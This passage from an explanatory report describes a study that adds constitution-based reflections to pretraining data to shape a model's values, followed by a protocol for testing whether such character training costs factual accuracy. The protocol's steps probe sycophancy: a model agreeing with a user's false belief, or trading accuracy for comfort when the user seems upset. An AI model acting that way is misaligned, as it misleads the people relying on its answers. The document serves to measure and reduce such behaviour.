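If later training puts existing knowledge at risk, a developer might teach the character while the model is still learning its facts. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) with models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. For about 10% of the pretraining documents, they had another model add a short first-person reflection that commented on the text in light of a constitution. The models learned to predict both the documents and the reflections. SFT on chats in the same persona then tied that persona to the assistant.

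The 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout pretraining chose the action consistent with the constitution in 66.7% of test cases, compared with 55.2% for a model without them. It also chose harmful actions about 18 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas unlike its training data. Adding the reflections only near the end of pretraining improved the model's values much less, although it worked well against attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

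General ability stayed about the same in most versions. It fell slightly in the larger models that trained on reflections near the end of pretraining, including one that had also seen them from the start. Minder and colleagues suggest that this may be chance, or that the models used some of their limited capacity for the persona instead of facts. The late stage also ran for nearly three times as many steps as the one it replaced. The researchers tested the models on TriviaQA only before chat training, so the results don't show how well the finished assistants recalled facts.

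The reflections made up 0.55% of the training text, but writing them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model. Developers can reuse them for other models, and for a larger model they would add less compute relative to pretraining. But the method only works for developers who pretrain their own models, and the experiment covered values, not a tone such as warmth. The values also weakened after further training on chemistry texts. Mixing in some of the earlier safety examples countered this, so replay can protect character as well as abilities.

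### A test protocol

Developers should test the character as well as the facts, because a model that has learned nothing new would easily pass the test of facts. Shi and colleagues' task-aligned models, for instance, kept most of their recall but gained little empathy on the main scale. The following protocol assumes that the developer has both the trained model and the original.

1. Ask both models about 1,000 factual questions in free text, and have the grader accept a correct answer in any wording. Count wrong answers and missing answers separately. This catches losses of recall that MMLU can miss, and it distinguishes false statements from a failure to answer. The format can matter a great deal. After the chemistry training, one of Minder and colleagues' models scored 40% when it had to answer with a letter, but 55% to 57% when it completed a sentence naming its choice.

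2. Ask the same questions with an emotional remark. Shi and colleagues' EMOFACT test uses sad, angry, happy and desperate contexts. This catches a character that puts comfort ahead of accuracy only when the user seems upset. The original model may also do worse with such remarks, so the relevant figure is the extra loss. If a remark lowers the original from 70% to 66% and the trained model from 69% to 58%, the extra loss is 11 − 4, or 7 points, although the two models are only a point apart on plain questions.

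3. Ask the same questions with a false belief, such as "I'm fairly sure it was 1879". This catches sycophancy. Some of the stated beliefs should be true, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would do well.

4. Train a second copy of the original on neutral data. It should use the same prompts and settings, and responses from the same author with the same facts and similar length, but without the trait. This catches damage from the dataset or from fine-tuning itself. If both copies lose accuracy, the developer should change the data or add replay. If only the copy with the character does, the trait is the likelier cause, and the developer can limit where the model expresses it. This step roughly doubles the cost of training.

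5. Give every model exactly the same questions, and compare the answers one by one with McNemar's test. This catches differences that are only chance. The models should also run in the same session with the same grader. In one of de la Fuente and Conmy's comparisons of misconduct, a gap of 8.3 points between two models shrank to 0.2 points when they measured both together.
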